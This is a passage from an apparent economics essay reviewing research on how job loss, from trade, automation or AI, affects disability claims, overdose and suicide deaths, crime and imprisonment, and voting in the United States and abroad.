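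*Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes 57 percent of the decline in new applications to better job opportunities for less-skilled men, and little of it to stricter judging of claims. Jobs that people with health problems can do seem to reduce claims with less hardship than refusing benefits to people who have already stopped working.

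A bill under consideration in September 2026 would lower the Social Security retirement age for people in physically demanding jobs, as Hurley (2026) reported in *New bill aims to lower Social Security retirement age for some workers*. Austria's experience is a reason for caution, but the two programs differ. Austrian steelworkers had to stay out of work to keep their unemployment benefits, whereas Americans who have reached full retirement age can draw a full pension and earn as much as they like. If the bill lowered that age, the machine operator could claim without proving that she was disabled and could still take a part-time job. The accountant whose employer replaced him with software would get nothing from the bill, because his job was not physically demanding.

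## Death records: job loss, drugs, alcohol and suicide

Disability awards and early pensions affect how long some people live, but economists have argued far more about whether job loss itself kills people. In 2015 Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54, after falling by about 2 percent a year for two decades, rose by 34 per 100,000 between 1999 and 2013. The rates for Black and Hispanic Americans and for people in other rich countries kept falling. Among white people with no education beyond high school, the rate rose by 134 per 100,000. Drugs, alcohol and suicide caused most of the increase. Part of it occurred because the average person in that age group became slightly older as the baby boomers aged, but this doesn't explain the contrast with other countries.

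### Despair or drug supply

In 2017 Case and Deaton proposed a theory of "cumulative disadvantage", in which each generation of less-educated workers found worse jobs than the one before, and the damage to their pay, marriages and health built up over decades. They did not claim that a bad year in the job market causes a surge in overdoses. Under this account, a factory closure would add to the damage, but the deaths might come many years later and among people who had never worked there.

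Their critics blame the supply of opioids, the family of drugs that includes prescription painkillers, heroin and fentanyl. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and promoted it heavily to doctors. Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to use triplicate forms when prescribing opioids, and Purdue's internal documents show that the company saw them as an obstacle to sales. Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell (2022) found that in the years after the launch, less than half as much OxyContin per person reached those states as reached other states. Before 1996 the five states had higher overdose death rates than the rest of the country, but soon afterwards their rates were lower. Texas and New York have little in common economically, so it is hard to think of a job-market change that would have caused this reversal at that time.

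Ruhm (2018) found that drug deaths grew faster between 1999 and 2015 in counties in economic decline, but that economic conditions accounted for less than a tenth of the total rise. Currie and Schwandt (2021) accept that places and generations with poor job prospects later had more opioid deaths, but they consider the effect modest relative to the size of the epidemic. Evidence from other countries supports their view. In Spain, for example, displaced workers lose a third of their earnings, but there has been no rise in overdoses comparable to the American one.

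Defenders of the thesis answer that unemployment and income are poor measures of what Case and Deaton had in mind. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, argue that these measures miss a lasting loss of opportunity and the change in local life that follows. A better test would compare deaths before and after a sudden, permanent loss of jobs that was unrelated to drugs.

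### Deaths in counties exposed to Chinese trade

The trade law of 2000 provides such a test. Chinese goods already faced low American tariffs, but the president had to renew them every year or they would have jumped to rates that Congress set in 1930. The 2000 law removed that threat, which mattered most in industries where the 1930 rates were highest. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, Pierce and Schott (2018) calculated the gap between the two rates for each industry, then averaged the gaps for each county according to its mix of jobs in 1990. This is a shift-share design with tariffs in place of imports. Congress could not have set the 1930 rates in response to the opioid epidemic, which makes the measure unusually clean.

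The study used every American death certificate from 1990 to 2013 to compare counties at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure to the trade shock. Overdose death rates in the two groups moved together until 2000. After that, the more exposed counties had 2 to 3 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year, compared with an average county rate of 5 in 2000. The increase appeared in most age groups from 20 to 54. Unemployment and disability payments also rose in these counties at the same time.

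Suicide and alcohol-related liver disease, two of the three "deaths of despair", did not respond. Autor, Dorn and Hanson mention in *When Work Disappears* (2019) that an earlier version of Pierce and Schott's paper had linked trade to suicide as well. The overdose result is also weaker when the comparison stays within a single state and year; an upward shift is still visible but much less precise. That matters because OxyContin's early marketing differed by state. Pierce and Schott controlled for state opioid laws, which hardly changed their estimate, but those laws dated from 2006 to 2012, a decade after the drug's launch.

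Only white residents died of overdoses at a higher rate. White people held 84 percent of manufacturing jobs and made up 82 percent of the population, so the racial makeup of the factory workforce cannot explain much of this, although white workers held more of the best-paid factory jobs. Doctors have long been less willing to prescribe opioids to Black patients, which may be a better explanation. If so, job loss killed people mainly where they could get opioids.

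Disability insurance may itself have contributed to addiction. Pierce and Schott suggest that displaced workers who applied for benefits may have received their first opioid prescription while documenting their pain, but they had no individual prescription records to check this. Morden and co-authors (2014) found that more than two in five disabled Medicare recipients under 65 filled an opioid prescription in a given year, but many of them would have had severe pain whether or not they had lost a job.

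### Young men, marriage and early death

Autor and colleagues applied the method from their earlier work on commuting zones to adults under 40 from 1990 to 2014. They measured the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in China's share of the market for a zone's products, roughly the average zone's increase per decade. Such a rise lowered the share of young women who were married by 0.95 points, reduced births by 1.5 per 1,000 women a year, and raised the share of children living in poverty by 0.61 points.

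Shocks to industries that employed mostly men reduced marriage rates, while shocks to industries that employed mostly women increased them. General hardship would have changed marriage rates in the same direction in both cases, so the pattern suggests that men became less attractive as husbands when their earnings fell relative to women's.

The study measures the gap in deaths between men and women aged 20 to 39. The figures below are extra male deaths, relative to female deaths, per 100,000 adults of each sex over ten years.

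| Cause | Change in the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and alcohol poisoning | +19.5 | 6.7 |
| HIV/AIDS | +21.6 | 8.6 |
| Homicide | +14.0 | 8.5 |
| Accidents | +4.0 | 8.4 |
| Suicide | −2.4 | 4.3 |
| All other causes | +7.7 | 5.5 |
| **All causes** | **+64.4** | **22.3** |

The poisoning figure works out to about 2 deaths per 100,000 a year, close to the county estimate, although the two studies cover different ages and measure exposure differently. The estimates again show no effect on suicide. The HIV result needs more caution because AIDS deaths fell sharply after new treatments arrived in 1996, and they fell at different speeds in different cities for reasons that had little to do with imports. Autor and colleagues point out that some of those deaths may still reflect injecting drug use.

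### Car plants and robots

Car plants often close with little warning, and their workers rarely find comparable jobs nearby. Venkataramani and colleagues compared 29 manufacturing counties in areas that lost an assembly plant between 2002 and 2009 with 83 where the local plant stayed open. Before the closures, the two groups had similar opioid death rates, about 1 per 100,000 working-age adults. Five years after a closure, the rate had risen by 8.6 per 100,000 more in the affected counties than in the others (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6). The rate in the other counties was then about 12 per 100,000.

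White men aged 18 to 34 fared worst, with 20.1 extra deaths per 100,000. Many were probably too young to have built a career at the plant, so the closure may have harmed people who had expected to work there as well as those who did. The extra deaths among young white adults more often involved heroin and other illicit opioids, while those among older white men more often involved prescription drugs.

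The study's weakness is that only ten commuting zones lost a plant. Its method accounts for nationwide changes in the drug supply, but if heroin dealers happened to expand in several of those ten areas in the years after the closures, the estimate would include the resulting deaths. The study's 112 counties together held only 2.7 percent of working-age Americans, so even an effect this large explains very little of the national death toll.

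*Death by Robots* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) found that automation with industrial robots between 1993 and 2007 raised death rates among men and women aged 45 to 54. Each extra robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men of that age and four more per 100,000 women, according to a summary from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Suicides rose, as did deaths from overdoses, homicide and heart disease, though the pattern differed by age and sex. It isn't obvious why the suicide result differs from that of the trade studies.

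### What happened to individual men

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked Pennsylvania payroll records from the 1970s and 1980s to Social Security death records, so they could see whether the people who died were the ones who had lost their jobs, which county data cannot show. Among men with long service, those who lost their jobs in a mass layoff were 50 to 100 percent more likely to die in the following year than similar men who did not. The effect faded, but after 20 years their annual risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the higher risk lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

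A rough calculation lets us compare this with the county studies. Suppose a man of 45 normally has a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying within a year. If he lost his job in a mass layoff, that chance would rise to between 4.5 and 6 in 1,000. If 1,000 such men lost their jobs in a county of 100,000 people, the county would have 1.5 to 3 extra deaths in the first year.

The Pennsylvania layoffs took place a decade or more before OxyContin was introduced, so job loss can evidently shorten lives without the drug. The Pennsylvania records do not include causes of death, but Danish records do. Browning and Heinesen (2012) found that Danish workers who lost jobs in plant closures were more likely to die from heart disease, suicide and alcohol-related illness, despite Denmark's generous benefits.

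Ruhm (2000) found that when a state's unemployment rate rises by one percentage point, total deaths fall by about 0.5 percent while suicides rise by about 1.3 percent. In a recession, people who keep their jobs drive less and breathe cleaner air, so a flat or falling total can hide extra deaths among people who lost theirs.

### The toll in a county of 100,000

By Pierce and Schott's estimate, a county of 100,000 people with 5 overdose deaths in 2000 would have about 2.5 more deaths a year at the 75th percentile of trade exposure than at the 25th. That adds up to roughly 32 more deaths between 2001 and 2013.

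Nationally, overdose deaths rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 14 in 2013 and 31 in 2023. The 2.5 extra deaths equal almost a third of the rise from 2000 to 2013 and, if the effect stayed the same size after the study ended, a tenth of the rise from 2000 to 2023. These fractions are not the share of American overdose deaths that trade caused because, as Pierce and Schott acknowledge, their estimate only compares counties that were more exposed to trade with counties that were less exposed.

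The effect probably grew as drugs became deadlier, because each extra person at risk was more likely to die. Suppose the county has 1,000 heavy opioid users and factory closures raise that number to 1,500. If a user of prescription pills has a 0.5 percent chance of dying each year and a user of fentanyl has a 2.5 percent chance, the 500 additional users would mean 2.5 extra deaths a year with pills and 12.5 with fentanyl. These numbers are invented, except that the pill case reproduces the 2.5 extra deaths given earlier.

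| Overdose deaths a year | Pills | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|
| No factory closures (1,000 users) | 5 | 25 |
| Factory closures (1,500 users) | 7.5 | 37.5 |

Deaths rise from 5 to 37.5, an increase of 32.5. Closures alone would have added 2.5 and fentanyl alone 20. The other 10 happened only because the county had both. There would have been 30 fewer deaths without fentanyl and 12.5 fewer without the closures. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 42.5, more than the total increase, because each includes the 10 deaths that required both causes.

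The two sides can agree on the data and still disagree about the cause. The drug supply explains why deaths rose so much nationally and why Spain avoided a similar rise, while job loss helps explain why some American counties suffered more than others. The number of jobs lost to AI therefore could not by itself predict overdose deaths, because the same layoffs would lead to far more deaths when the drugs on sale were more dangerous.

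### Whether income support and health cover saved lives

Dow, Godøy, Lowenstein and Reich (2020) studied changes in state minimum wages and in the earned-income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers through the tax system. Among adults with no education beyond high school, a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduced suicides not involving drugs by 2.7 percent, and a 10 percent increase in the tax credit reduced them by 3.0 percent. Neither had a clear effect on deaths from drugs or alcohol.

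This is almost the reverse of the trade results, where overdoses rose and suicides did not. One possible reason is that both policies mainly help people with jobs. Someone who earns nothing all year gets no benefit from a higher minimum wage and no earned-income credit, so we can learn little from these results about what would protect a displaced machine operator.

Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2014) used state data from 1968 to 2008 and found that rising unemployment increased suicides less in states with more generous unemployment benefits, although the difference was small. Penn LDI reports that in the robot study, generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid both reduced the effect of automation on suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men. The effect was larger in states with low minimum wages or with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions.

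States that pay generous benefits also differ from others in many other ways, including their gun laws and hospitals, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one policy. *U.S. state policy contexts and mortality of working-age adults* scored state policies from 1999 to 2019 and found lower death rates, especially from alcohol, where labour policy was more liberal. It also found lower death rates where environmental policy and tobacco taxes were more liberal. Some of these links probably reflect other characteristics of the states that adopt such policies.

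More money can also do harm in the short run. Dobkin and Puller (2007) found that drug-related hospital admissions among Californians on SSI rose sharply in the first days of the month, when their cheques arrived. But over a whole year, extra disability income lowers the death rate of poorer recipients, so the finding is more a reason to change how benefits are paid than to stop paying them.

*Care for the China Syndrome* (Kim, Kim and Xiang, 2024) models workers who spend less on their health when they earn less. In the model, universal health insurance would have undone more than 80 percent of the damage that Chinese imports did to workers' health. But the model reproduces only about two-fifths of the damage that the researchers measured in survey data, so insurance would have undone roughly a third of the measured damage. Insurance would also have helped the hardest-hit places less. The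 paper leaves out overdoses and suicide, for which ordinary medical care may not be the best treatment. Oregon provides better evidence on mental health. The state allocated Medicaid places by lottery in 2008, and winning a place reduced depression but did not clearly improve the measures of physical health.

### The fall in overdose deaths since 2023

Overdose deaths rose by about 520 percent between 1999 and 2023, according to *About Overdose Prevention* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The count then fell 38 percent, from about 110,000 in the year to June 2023 to 67,798 in the year to March 2026, a provisional figure from CDC (2026). Most of the decline was in deaths involving fentanyl.

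Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, considered five possible causes. They judged that naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and buprenorphine, which treats addiction, had spread too little to explain much of the fall. Changes in the drug supply looked more promising. A related paper by Reuter and other researchers noted that US Reddit users reported a fentanyl "drought" in 2023, around the time China seems to have restricted sales of the chemicals used to make the drug. Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) called that paper "a bit speculative", because little is known about what China actually did. Midgette and Reuter also mention a purely epidemiological cause, such as the possibility that many of the people most at risk had already died, but they could not assess its effect.

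The job market did not improve nearly enough to explain a fall in overdose deaths this large, and manufacturing employment slipped between 2023 and 2025. The geography also fits an economic explanation poorly. In 2025, deaths fell by at least 25 percent in Alabama and in North Carolina, home of Hickory's furniture factories, but rose by 10 percent or more in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado (CDC, *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025*, 2026). Deaths rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026 (Jennings, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, 2026).

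The fall in overdose deaths is strong evidence that drug supply drives the national total. It is weaker evidence against the claim that job loss puts more people at risk. In the invented county, replacing fentanyl with pills would cut the deaths due to closures from 12.5 to 2.5 even if no factory reopened, but the 500 extra users would still be there if a deadlier drug arrived. PBS's *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025* (2026) reports that a laboratory that tracks street drugs had identified 23 new ones by May 2026, compared with 27 in all of 2025, and that one of them may be ten times as strong as fentanyl.

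Suicide and alcohol deaths have followed a different course from overdoses. The suicide rate rose from 10.4 per 100,000 in 2000 to 14.2 in 2018, was at the same level in 2022 and had fallen only slightly by 2024. Alcohol deaths jumped during the pandemic and have declined since 2021, but in 2023 they were still well above their 2019 level. A fentanyl shortage can do little to reduce either, so any lasting effect of despair on American death rates should be easier to see here than in the overdose figures. Yet Pierce and Schott found no effect of trade on deaths from suicide or liver disease.

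## Court and prison records: job loss and incarceration

American trade studies measure imprisonment less well than any other possible consequence of job loss. Researchers can count almost every death in a county exposed to Chinese imports, but they know much less about who went to prison. In a footnote to their 2021 follow-up, Autor and colleagues mention that former factory workers may end up in prison, in the armed forces, homeless or dead. They observe these outcomes only imperfectly and expect them to be much less common than leaving work or changing jobs.

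There is little American evidence on how import competition affects crime. *Places versus people*, by Autor and colleagues, lists the local damage from import competition and cites a study of Brazil for the effect on crime.

### Crime in places that lost factory jobs

Brazil cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, and some industries lost far more protection than others. *Economic Shocks and Crime* (Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea, 2018) compared regions by how much protection their local industries had lost. Homicides rose in the harder-hit regions relative to the others, then fell back.

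Unemployment is only one possible reason homicides rose. The tariff cuts also left local governments with less to spend on public services, as Chinese imports did in American towns, and they changed the level of inequality. Because jobs, services and inequality changed at different speeds, the researchers could estimate how much the job market contributed, and they attributed most of the rise to it. The size of the effect may be different in the United States, because Brazil had 30.7 homicides per 100,000 people in 2017, more than five times the American rate.

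The best-known American account is older than the China shock. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued in *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) and *When Work Disappears* (1996) that the loss of factory jobs undermined Black neighbourhoods in cities such as Chicago. Men without steady work were less likely to marry, better-off families moved away, and crime and the drug trade grew among those who stayed.

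In *Torn Apart?*, Gould (2021) tested much of this account by comparing American cities from 1960 to 2010. Where manufacturing declined, Black residents had lower wages and employment, fewer marriages, more poverty and higher death rates. White residents suffered many of the same effects, but less severely. This supports Wilson's view of what factory jobs did for Black families, though none of these outcomes directly measures crime or incarceration.

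### What happened to workers after a layoff

A study that counts arrests will find more crime than one that counts prison terms, even if people behaved identically in both, because fewer people remain at each stage of the legal process. If a laid-off man steals tools from a building site, the police may never identify him. If they do, they may not arrest him, and an arrest may not lead to a charge, a conviction or a prison term.

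Three studies link job records to court files, and each counts crime at a different stage of the legal process. *Job Displacement and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2016) follows Danish men who lost long-held jobs between 1990 and 1994. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) covers men who lost formal jobs between 2012 and 2014. *The Effects of Job Loss on Crime* (Rose, 2018) covers people whom Washington State's corrections department had already imprisoned or supervised on probation.

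| | Denmark | Brazil | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Men aged 30–49, at least three years with their firm | Men aged 20–50 | Men and women with a criminal record |
| What counts as crime | An offence that led to a conviction | A prosecution | An offence that led to a charge |
| Rate before the layoff | 1.33% a year | 0.52% a year | About 5% a quarter |
| Rise after the layoff | 0.52 points in the first year | 0.12 points a year over four years | 2.2 points in the first quarter |

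These are increases of about 39, 23 and 40 percent over the earlier rates. The rates are not comparable with one another because the Danish figure includes drink-driving, which accounts for about a third of convictions there, and the Brazilian files include the defendant's name in only 8 million of 14.5 million cases.

All three studies use mass layoffs because an employer may fire an individual worker for stealing or drinking, and then the behaviour caused the job loss. The Danish study also dates each crime by the day of the offence and counts only crimes committed after the layoff. Rose compared about 2,800 people who lost their jobs with 3,400 colleagues at the same firms who did not. None of the studies found that crime was rising among the displaced workers before they lost their jobs.

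Police might also watch unemployed men more closely, which would raise prosecutions even if crime did not change. Britto and colleagues checked this by looking only at cases in which police caught men in the act, because officers have less discretion in them. Those cases rose by 134 percent, so closer policing is unlikely to explain the result.

The Danish estimate is based on few people. The sample had 102,376 men, and between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of them lost their jobs in a mass layoff each year. That is a few thousand men over five years, so the extra offenders in the first year after a layoff numbered a few dozen at most. The Brazilian estimate draws on far more layoffs and is much more precise.

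Crime among displaced workers stayed higher for at least four years in Denmark and Brazil. In Washington, new charges returned to their usual level after about five quarters, but by then some offenders were in prison and had little chance to reoffend outside. Over three years, about a quarter of the displaced workers' former colleagues offended, and the displaced workers were about 7 percentage points more likely to do so.

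### Lost income, idle time and stress

A layoff could lead to crime because people need money, have more free time, or become angry or distressed. Poorer public services can explain little of the effect in these studies of individuals, because Rose compares colleagues at the same firm, and the Danish and Brazilian estimates hold up in comparisons of people within the same municipality.

The Danish results suggest a financial motive. Property crime, mostly theft, rose by 0.38 percentage points from a rate of only 0.13 percent a year, while violent crime did not clearly change. Among men with no education beyond high school, property crime rose by 0.97 points. The overall effect was about three times as large for single men as for others, perhaps because a partner's wage helps pay the bills.

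In Brazil, robbery prosecutions rose by 91 percent, but homicide prosecutions also rose by 32 percent and cases of disobeying an official order by 44 percent. Even homicides with no other charge attached became more common, which is hard to explain by a need for cash. Britto and colleagues suggest psychological stress as a further cause, though they did not measure it directly.

Rose found that property crime and domestic violence both roughly doubled in Washington. A man who has lost his job is under more strain and spends more time at home with his family, so it is difficult to separate the effects of stress and idle time on domestic violence. The Brazilian study left out domestic violence, an offence that rose especially sharply in Washington, because judges often seal those cases.

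### What unemployment benefits changed

Unemployment benefits help separate these explanations because they give people money but also let them stay out of work longer. If idle time were the main problem, benefits would increase crime.

In Brazil, someone who has claimed unemployment benefits after one layoff can claim again only if the next layoff comes at least 16 months after the first. Britto and colleagues used this rule as a natural experiment, comparing men who lost a second job just before and just after the 16-month mark. Those who qualified could receive up to five months of benefits, worth nearly 80 percent of their old pay on average.

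Over the next six months, prosecutions were 21 percent less common among men who just qualified for benefits than among those who just missed out. This was despite the men who qualified having more idle time, as they worked 39 percent fewer months. The researchers conclude that benefits completely offset the effect of job loss, but the estimate is too uncertain to support that, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of about 44 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. Everyone in the comparison had lost two jobs in less than two years, which makes them an unusually insecure group.

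The evidence from the end of the benefit period is stronger. Britto and colleagues matched 3.2 million benefit recipients with similar men who had jobs. When the payments stopped, arrests of recipients caught committing a crime jumped by 36 percent, and by 55 percent among younger men. The recipients had lost their jobs months earlier, so the shock of the layoff does not explain the timing. Five months of benefits seem to have delayed much of the crime rather than prevented it.

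Washington's unemployment benefits rise with past earnings up to a maximum. Among people below the maximum, those with higher earnings, and therefore higher benefits, committed fewer offences after losing a job. Offending mostly stopped falling with earnings once benefits reached the maximum. Rose estimates that a 10 percent higher benefit reduced the share of people who offended over the next nine months by about 5 percent. The estimate is smaller and less precise if the analysis allows for a curved relationship between earnings and crime.

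Other evidence suggests that idle time matters too. In early experiments in Baltimore, Texas and Georgia, researchers randomly gave unemployment benefits to some people leaving prison. Recipients reoffended about as often as those who received none, but they worked and looked for work much less. Later analyses suggested that the money reduced crime and the extra free time increased it, so the two effects cancelled out. Britto and colleagues report that a later version of the Danish study found no effect of unemployment benefits on crime, at least when recipients did not have to train or look for work.

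Other payments have had mixed effects. Britto and colleagues review one study that found Alaska's yearly payment to all residents reduced property crime by 10 percent but increased substance-abuse incidents by 8 percent. They also review two that found cuts to food assistance and other welfare made people with criminal records more likely to reoffend.

Losing a disability benefit can also lead to crime. A 1996 law required Social Security to reassess children on SSI, the means-tested disability benefit, under the adult rules when they turned 18. *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, 2022) compared young people who turned 18 just before and just after the change. Over the next two decades, those who lost the benefit faced more criminal charges, mainly for offences that bring in money, such as theft and fraud. They were also more likely to go to prison. The cost of policing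 and imprisoning them cancelled out nearly all the money the government saved. These were disabled teenagers from poor families, so the result is weak evidence of what a 55-year-old would do if Social Security turned down her claim.

### How crime becomes imprisonment

In the Danish data, about half of criminal charges led to a conviction, and about a quarter of convicted men received a prison term. If about a quarter of the extra convictions after a layoff also led to prison, 1,000 displaced men would receive about five more convictions in the first year and one or two more prison terms.

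In Washington, displaced workers were about 1 percentage point more likely than their former colleagues to be in state prison three years later, or about 10 more prisoners per 1,000 displaced workers. This figure excludes local jails, but everyone in the study already had a criminal record, so the figure for ordinary workers is probably much lower. The 2013 China study implies about 99 new disability recipients per 1,000 people who lost employment. The two groups are very different, but the numbers support the expectation that prison accounts for a small share of the people who leave work.

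The number of prisoners also depends on how courts punish the crimes that follow a layoff:

people in prison at any time = convictions per year × share sent to prison × average years served

Suppose layoffs lead to 100 extra convictions a year in each of two places. In the first, judges imprison a quarter of the offenders for an average of one month, which adds about two people to the prison population. In the second, they imprison half for an average of two years, which adds 100 people, about 50 times as many, even though the layoffs and crimes are the same.

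Crime in the United States began to fall in the early 1990s, but the prison population kept growing until 2009, largely because legislatures had required longer sentences and courts sent more offenders to prison. Crime continued to fall during the recession of 2008–09, when unemployment rose sharply. Researchers who compared factory jobs with prison numbers over these decades could easily mistake the effect of sentencing changes for an effect of job loss.

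Job loss also explains only a small part of serious crime, because many offenders have no job to lose. In Rose's data, fewer than a third of people with a serious criminal record had formal work in a typical quarter, and 80 percent of those arrested earned nothing in the quarter of their arrest.

Prison can make a period without work much longer. Bennett and Ouazad found that, from the fourth year after their layoff, Danish men who had received a prison sentence earned at least 14,000 kroner a year less than their time in prison would explain. Employers may have avoided hiring these men, or the men may have had worse prospects to begin with.

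### Age, sex and schooling

Men account for 81 percent of prosecutions in the Brazilian data and 86 percent of Danish convictions. The main results in both countries cover only men, and Washington's sample is about four-fifths male. None of the three studies shows how women in their mid-fifties respond to losing a factory job.

In Brazil, the rise in crime was concentrated among younger men and those who had not been in their jobs long. Unemployment benefits reduced prosecutions by 30 percent among men under 30 but had no clear effect on older men. But the Danish men were all at least 30 when they lost their jobs, so the risk is not limited to the young.

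The Danish effect came mainly from men with no more than a high-school education, but in Brazil schooling and previous pay made little difference. It is therefore unclear how often a displaced accountant would turn to crime. An office layoff that mainly affected women or older staff would probably lead to less crime than one that put the same number of young men out of work.

Layoffs can also affect young people who never worked for the employer. In Brazil, sons who lived with a laid-off parent were 18 percent more likely to face prosecution, although their own jobs and earnings had not changed. Layoff studies leave out young people who cannot find a first job, even though American factories shrank partly by hiring fewer young people. *Crime Scars*, by Bell, Bindler and Machin, used American and British data and found that people who left school during a recession were more likely to commit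 crimes later in life than those who left when jobs were plentiful.

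## Election returns: job loss, compensation and votes

Nearly everyone who loses a job can vote, and so can neighbours who fear losing theirs. Governments have often helped displaced workers partly to head off a reaction at the polls. John F. Kennedy's promise of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) helped him win union support for lower tariffs, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

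Political stability is a vague term, but researchers can observe four signs that a country is losing it:

- People vote for anti-system parties, which campaign against basic institutions such as the European Union or the courts and not only against the government of the day.
- Politics polarises, so that moderates lose ground to candidates further to the left and right.
- Voters demand that the government block whatever is destroying the jobs, for example with tariffs on imports or bans on data centres.
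- The programme meant to compensate the losers loses its own political support and closes.

The list excludes changes of government, because elections are meant to let voters remove an unpopular party. American results need careful reading because the country has only two large parties. A radical movement usually grows inside one of them, and a county can switch parties without becoming more radical.

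### Import competition and the loss of moderates

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues applied the China-shock method to American elections between 2000 and 2016. Congressional districts cut across commuting zones, so they split the country into 3,772 areas, each the overlap of one county and one district, and assigned each area the import exposure of its commuting zone. The table shows how much more each outcome rose in areas at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th.

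| Outcome | Extra rise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters, 2002–10 | 2.6 points | 1.0 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–10 | 11.8 points | 5.9 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–16 | 13.2 points | 7.7 |
| Donations from left-leaning donors, 2002–10 | 35% | 15 |
| Donations from moderate donors, 2002–10 | 12% | 10 |
| Donations from right-leaning donors, 2002–10 | 23% | 13 |
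| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–16 | 1.0 point | 0.5 |

Only the results for turnout, Republican victories and left-leaning donors are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The estimate for Republican victories barely qualifies, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 23 points. The effect on victories did not appear until 2010, when many candidates from the conservative Tea Party movement won seats, and lasted until at least 2016.

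Republicans won more seats in exposed districts without clearly winning a larger share of the House vote. They seem to have gained vote share in competitive districts and lost it in safe ones, although these estimates are imprecise. If a party's share rises from 49 to 51 percent in a competitive district and falls from 70 to 66 percent in a safe one, for example, its average share drops by a point but it now holds both seats.

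Moderate Democrats lost the most, and their falling chances account for 86 percent of conservative Republicans' gain by 2016. In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, exposure instead raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 points, again mainly by reducing the chances of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely, and they call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive".

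The effect on the presidential vote is only one point, but that can be enough to decide a close election. In a 2017 note, the same researchers calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if the China shock had been half as large. The calculation assumes that imports changed the result only through votes in the exposed places. Any other influence that moved the vote by a point in those three states could equally be said to have decided the election.

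Che and co-authors (2016) found that counties more exposed to the 2000 trade law at first moved towards the Democrats. That relationship had disappeared by 2016, and by then Republicans in Congress appear to have opposed free trade at least as often as Democrats. Exposed voters may simply have preferred whichever party promised to resist imports. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) found that members of Congress from exposed districts in both parties became more likely to vote for protectionist bills, and the effect was about twice as large in competitive seats as in safe ones.

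### NAFTA and the Democrats

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs on Mexican goods after January 1994. Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2022), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, measured how much protection each county stood to lose:

exposure of county *c* = Σⱼ (jobs in *j* × Mexico's strength in *j* × tariff on *j*) / Σⱼ (jobs in *j* × Mexico's strength in *j*)

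Here *j* is an industry, and Mexico's strength is its share of world exports in that industry relative to its share of all exports. The result is an average tariff weighted toward the local industries in which Mexico was already a strong competitor. If half of the weight fell on clothing with a 15 percent tariff and half on goods with no tariff, exposure would be 7.5 percent. Average exposure was 7.7 percent in the most exposed quarter of counties and 0.3 percent in the least exposed quarter.

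By 2000, employment in the most exposed counties had fallen about 4 to 7 percent relative to the least exposed, or 1.8 to 3.4 jobs for every 100 working-age residents. Employment in the two groups had followed similar trends until 1993, and people did not move away afterwards.

Benefits made up for little of the job loss. The most generous estimates are 0.07 extra TAA certifications and 0.17 extra disability awards per 100 people. Choi and colleagues calculate that the disability awards equal less than 10 percent of the lost jobs. That is close to the 9.9 percent ratio from the China shock, but the measures differ. The NAFTA figure compares a single year's awards with a lasting loss of jobs, so the total over several years could be larger.

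Before NAFTA, the most exposed counties, many of them in the upper South, were the most Democratic. By 2004 they had moved about 5.5 points towards the Republican presidential candidate relative to the least exposed counties. A shift of that size would turn an even split between the parties into a Republican lead of more than ten points.

This shift looks much larger than the one-point effect of Chinese imports, although the two studies compare different groups of places. Choi and colleagues suspect that publicity explains the difference. Ross Perot won 19 percent of the vote in 1992 on a campaign against NAFTA, and a Democratic president then pushed the agreement through Congress despite objections from his party's unions. Television news covered trade and jobs far more in 1992 and 1993 than when Congress eased trade with China.

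Counties with few graduates might have left the Democrats anyway, and the county result weakens when the researchers allow for the share of graduates. Surveys of individuals provide further evidence, since people who favoured limits on imports in 1992 had moved towards the Republicans when interviewed again in 1994. In a longer series of surveys, the shift among such people after 1992 was more than half as large as the gap in party loyalty between men and women. The published version, by Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024), reports a larger shift among white voters and social conservatives. Many of these voters already agreed with Republicans about abortion or guns, and NAFTA took away an economic reason for staying with the Democrats.

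### Nationalist parties in Europe

European countries usually have more parties, so a protest vote is easier to see. Colantone and Stanig (2018) compared regions of 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007, using Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for exposure to Chinese imports. More exposed regions gave more votes to nationalist and isolationist parties, as Equitable Growth also notes. In a separate study of the 2016 British referendum, Colantone and Stanig found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure added roughly two percentage points to the vote to leave the European Union.

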